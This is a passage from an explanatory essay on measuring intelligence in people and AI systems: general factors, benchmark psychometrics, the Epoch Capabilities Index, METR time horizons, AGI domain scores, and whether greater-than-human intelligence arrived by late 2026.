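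Even when test scores share a strong general factor, there are many pairs of people in which neither person does better on every test. Suppose scores on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. If we pick two people at random, the one who does better on the first test has only a two-in-three chance of doing better on the second.

### One factor, many possible causes

A general factor doesn't prove that a single ability causes all the results. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce one. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. By the formula above, the first component of five such tests accounts for 60% of the variation, even though no single ability causes it. Another explanation is that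 abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, which makes reading easier.

A factor also describes differences within the population whose scores produced it. People with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic, but a pocket calculator's ability to do arithmetic doesn't imply that it has a large vocabulary. Krakauer mentions evidence for a general factor in mice, which ranks mice against other mice on tests for mice. Psychologists could find one factor in people and another in mice and still have no scale that covers both species.

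### Language models as test subjects

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) as the mental tests. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The tests had an average loading of 0.81, meaning they correlated strongly with the factor. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether they had measured intelligence or achievement, since knowing a lot does not always mean reasoning well.

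In *Observational Scaling Laws*, also from 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto looked for principal components in the test scores of about a hundred public models. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family of models, the components rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so every tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount. This relation helps developers predict how a larger model will perform, but it does not support Kurzweil's inference that a billion times the computing power would bring a billion times the intelligence.

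In a 2023 study of only 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) rather than a single dominant one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists worked for decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and covering the abilities of AI systems may require a different set.

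Newer studies mostly support one strong factor that explains much, but not all, of the variation in scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found such a factor across all the benchmarks of a leaderboard. Once this factor was accounted for, models that did well on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

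In Krakauer's own analysis, the first component had its highest share, 90%, for 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. Part of that is because newer language models are better than older ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component's share fell to 77%.

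He also found signs that the factor weakens as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. The second group contains just four models, so the analysis needs to be repeated with more data before the decline can be treated as a finding.

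### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI used the general factor to build a working scale. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Tests from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, correlated almost as strongly as tests from the same category (0.68 against 0.79). Epoch AI warns that combining results from many years raises these correlations, for the same reason as with the schoolchildren. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 still means that a model that beats another on one benchmark will lose to it on a second almost one time in four.

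The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, and the curve is steeper for some benchmarks than for others. Epoch fits all the numbers together so that the curves match the known results as closely as possible.

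This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model and a newer one took an easy test, and the newer one also took a hard test, as did the latest model. Epoch can use the newer model's scores on both tests to estimate how far apart the old and latest models are. Without such links, each test would stop being useful once the best models got almost everything right.

Epoch AI itself describes an ECI value as "an abstract number". Two reference points fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Celsius, the zero is a convention, so it would be a mistake to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gaps have a meaning, but it depends on the S-shaped curves that Epoch assumed. Imagine a benchmark on which ten more points triple the odds of a correct answer:

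| ECI | Odds of a correct answer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 140 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 150 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 160 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

As with Walsh's logarithm, the pace depends on which column is used. It is steady in the first, exponential in the second and slowing by the end of the third. The ECI is therefore an interval scale by convention, and a graph of it can't show whether AI is improving exponentially.

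In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores, less than in the studies above and close to the usual figure for people. Every benchmark has a positive weight in this component. The second component is so small that it might be due to chance. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents, for instance by operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

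The post describes two possible reasons a first component appears, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

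Claude's pattern of test scores is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and Claude did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The post finds stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. Chalmers's correlation premise would be much easier to defend in a deep world.

Even if a single underlying ability explains the scores of AI models, the same scale would not measure people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarizes differences between AI models well, but it is derived only from AI models, just as the general factor in mice is derived only from mice. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and others are the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

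### A scale made of hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a measure of AI systems based on how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length, in human time, at which the system has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a system completes 90% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50% of the two-hour tasks and 20% of the ten-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes each task in a few minutes.

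The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

Hours have a true zero, so a 27-hour task is 27 times as long as a one-hour task, but that ratio compares tasks rather than minds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises as the time humans need for it increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside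 the 2-to-30-minute range, multiplying task length by the same factor adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, so the finding affects the early part of METR's trend more than the latest part.

The human times are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Long tasks are also scarce, since someone has to pay skilled people to do them. Even after METR doubled the number of long tasks in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

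A time horizon does not measure general intelligence, mainly because the same system has a different one for each kind of work. To multiply two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method, a person must multiply about a million pairs of digits, which takes more than eleven days without sleep at one pair per second. A laptop does it in a fraction of a second and can multiply far longer numbers. Its time horizon for multiplication runs to centuries of human work, but nobody considers it intelligent for that reason.

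Language models vary as well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the test was almost too easy to measure it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at long, untidy projects inside companies. He converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% reliability and found them 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because the horizons on one side of the comparison were converted from an index, not measured. Still, a gap that large makes it unsafe to assume that a horizon for one kind of work applies to another.

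METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Training is harder where success is vague or takes months to confirm, and choosing a research direction has both problems.

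### Uneven profiles

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. To try to cover the whole range of human thinking, they took ten domains from a leading psychological theory of human abilities and made each worth up to ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
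|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores the same as GPT-4 in three domains and higher in the other seven. Anyone who accepts the individual scores can therefore rank GPT-5 above GPT-4 without deciding how much each domain should count. An adult with ten points in every domain would rank above both models in the same way.

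The totals are less informative. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide a complete failure in one domain behind an excellent result in another. GPT-5, for example, cannot store new long-term memories at all. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, both models would get zero.

The scale also stops at the adult's level. A system that calculated a million times faster than any person would earn no points beyond its ten, so a perfect total can show that AI has matched people but not that it has surpassed them. Newer models presumably score higher than GPT-5 did, but to forecast minds greater than human we need tests that can measure performance above the human level.

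*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems in one field, theoretical physics. It has 50 unpublished problems from current research, supplied by experts, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A leading expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less, but Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, solved 49 at an average cost of less than $3. It had seemed to get several more wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

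Chandra and colleagues conclude that AI agents (models that can use tools) know more fields than any individual physicist and calculate as well as the leading experts in each, but they don't conclude that the agents are better physicists. Calculation comes late in research, after someone has found a question worth asking and put it in a form that can be worked out. In the researchers' experience, agents that have to propose their own problems fixate on details that would bore a physicist, and they are poor at switching to an easier question when the first proves too hard. The researchers present this as an impression they could not quantify.

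A month later, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested language models on a very different list of tasks. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks for a simulated robot with two arms, two legs and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then had ten scored attempts at it in new rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

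The results behind this average were uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. Most adults can load a washing machine with their own hands, but the test does not show that people are better at controlling this robot, because a person who wrote code to steer it might also drop the dishes.

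It is uncertain how long such weaknesses will last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot-control systems with an older one called π0. The best system's odds of beating π0 rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. General-purpose language models now hold the first two places, ahead of systems built for robots. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. Playground calculates that at this pace the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading benchmark within a year, but three months of data is a limited basis for a one-year forecast.

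### Has "greater than human" arrived?

Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. We can apply dominance to his forecast only if we specify which people, as well as which abilities, we are comparing. The next table compares the best public systems of late 2026 with a typical adult and skilled specialists.

| Ability | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with specialists |
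|---|---|---|
| Research calculations in physics | Ahead | Level, and ahead in breadth |
| Programming with checkable results | Ahead | Usually level or ahead |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Unclear | Behind |
| Designing useful tests of AI | Unclear | Behind |
| Loading a washing machine | Behind | Behind |

The systems don't dominate typical adults or specialists. Their clearest failure against a typical adult is the laundry. One could exclude that task, since Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only intellectual activities. The systems would then be much closer to dominating a typical adult, because most adults, like the systems, could not design a test that METR's staff would find useful. They still would not dominate specialists, who remain better at tasks that require judgement.

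A composite score leads to a different answer. We can treat the physics calculations and the robot tasks as two abilities, and assume that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as good at physics as GPT-6 Astra. We can then compare GPT-6.2 Astra with an adult who can solve none of the 50 physics problems and a physicist who can solve ten, assuming that both people succeed at every household and industrial task.

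| | Physics | Household and industrial tasks | Equal weights | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 98 | 61 | 79.5 | 68.4 |
| Adult | 0 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Physicist | 20 | 100 | 60 | 84 |

With equal weights, the AI system scores well above both people. It stays ahead of the physicist until household and industrial tasks make up two thirds of the total weight, and ahead of the adult until they make up about 72%. Multiplying the scores, which reduced GPT-5 to zero earlier, now puts the AI system ahead of the adult, because this time the adult has the zero. People's abilities are uneven too, and this shows when the composite includes research physics.

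Some scholars therefore think that we ask too much of machines. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four UC San Diego researchers, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, concluded that current language models are already AGI "by reasonable standards". Their claim is about reaching the human level, whereas Vinge predicted intelligence "greater" than human. He had also already declined to count a perfect score on intelligence tests as the event he was predicting.

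Greater-than-human intelligence had arrived by December 2026, within Vinge's range of dates, if measured by the composite with equal weights. It had not yet arrived if measured by dominance, though Vinge's range runs until 2030. The results differ because only the composite lets a high score in physics offset a low score in laundry. Vinge's argument needs only the abilities behind technological progress. Among those abilities, the systems matched or surpassed specialists at much of the work that a computer can check, but were still behind them at deciding which work was worth doing.
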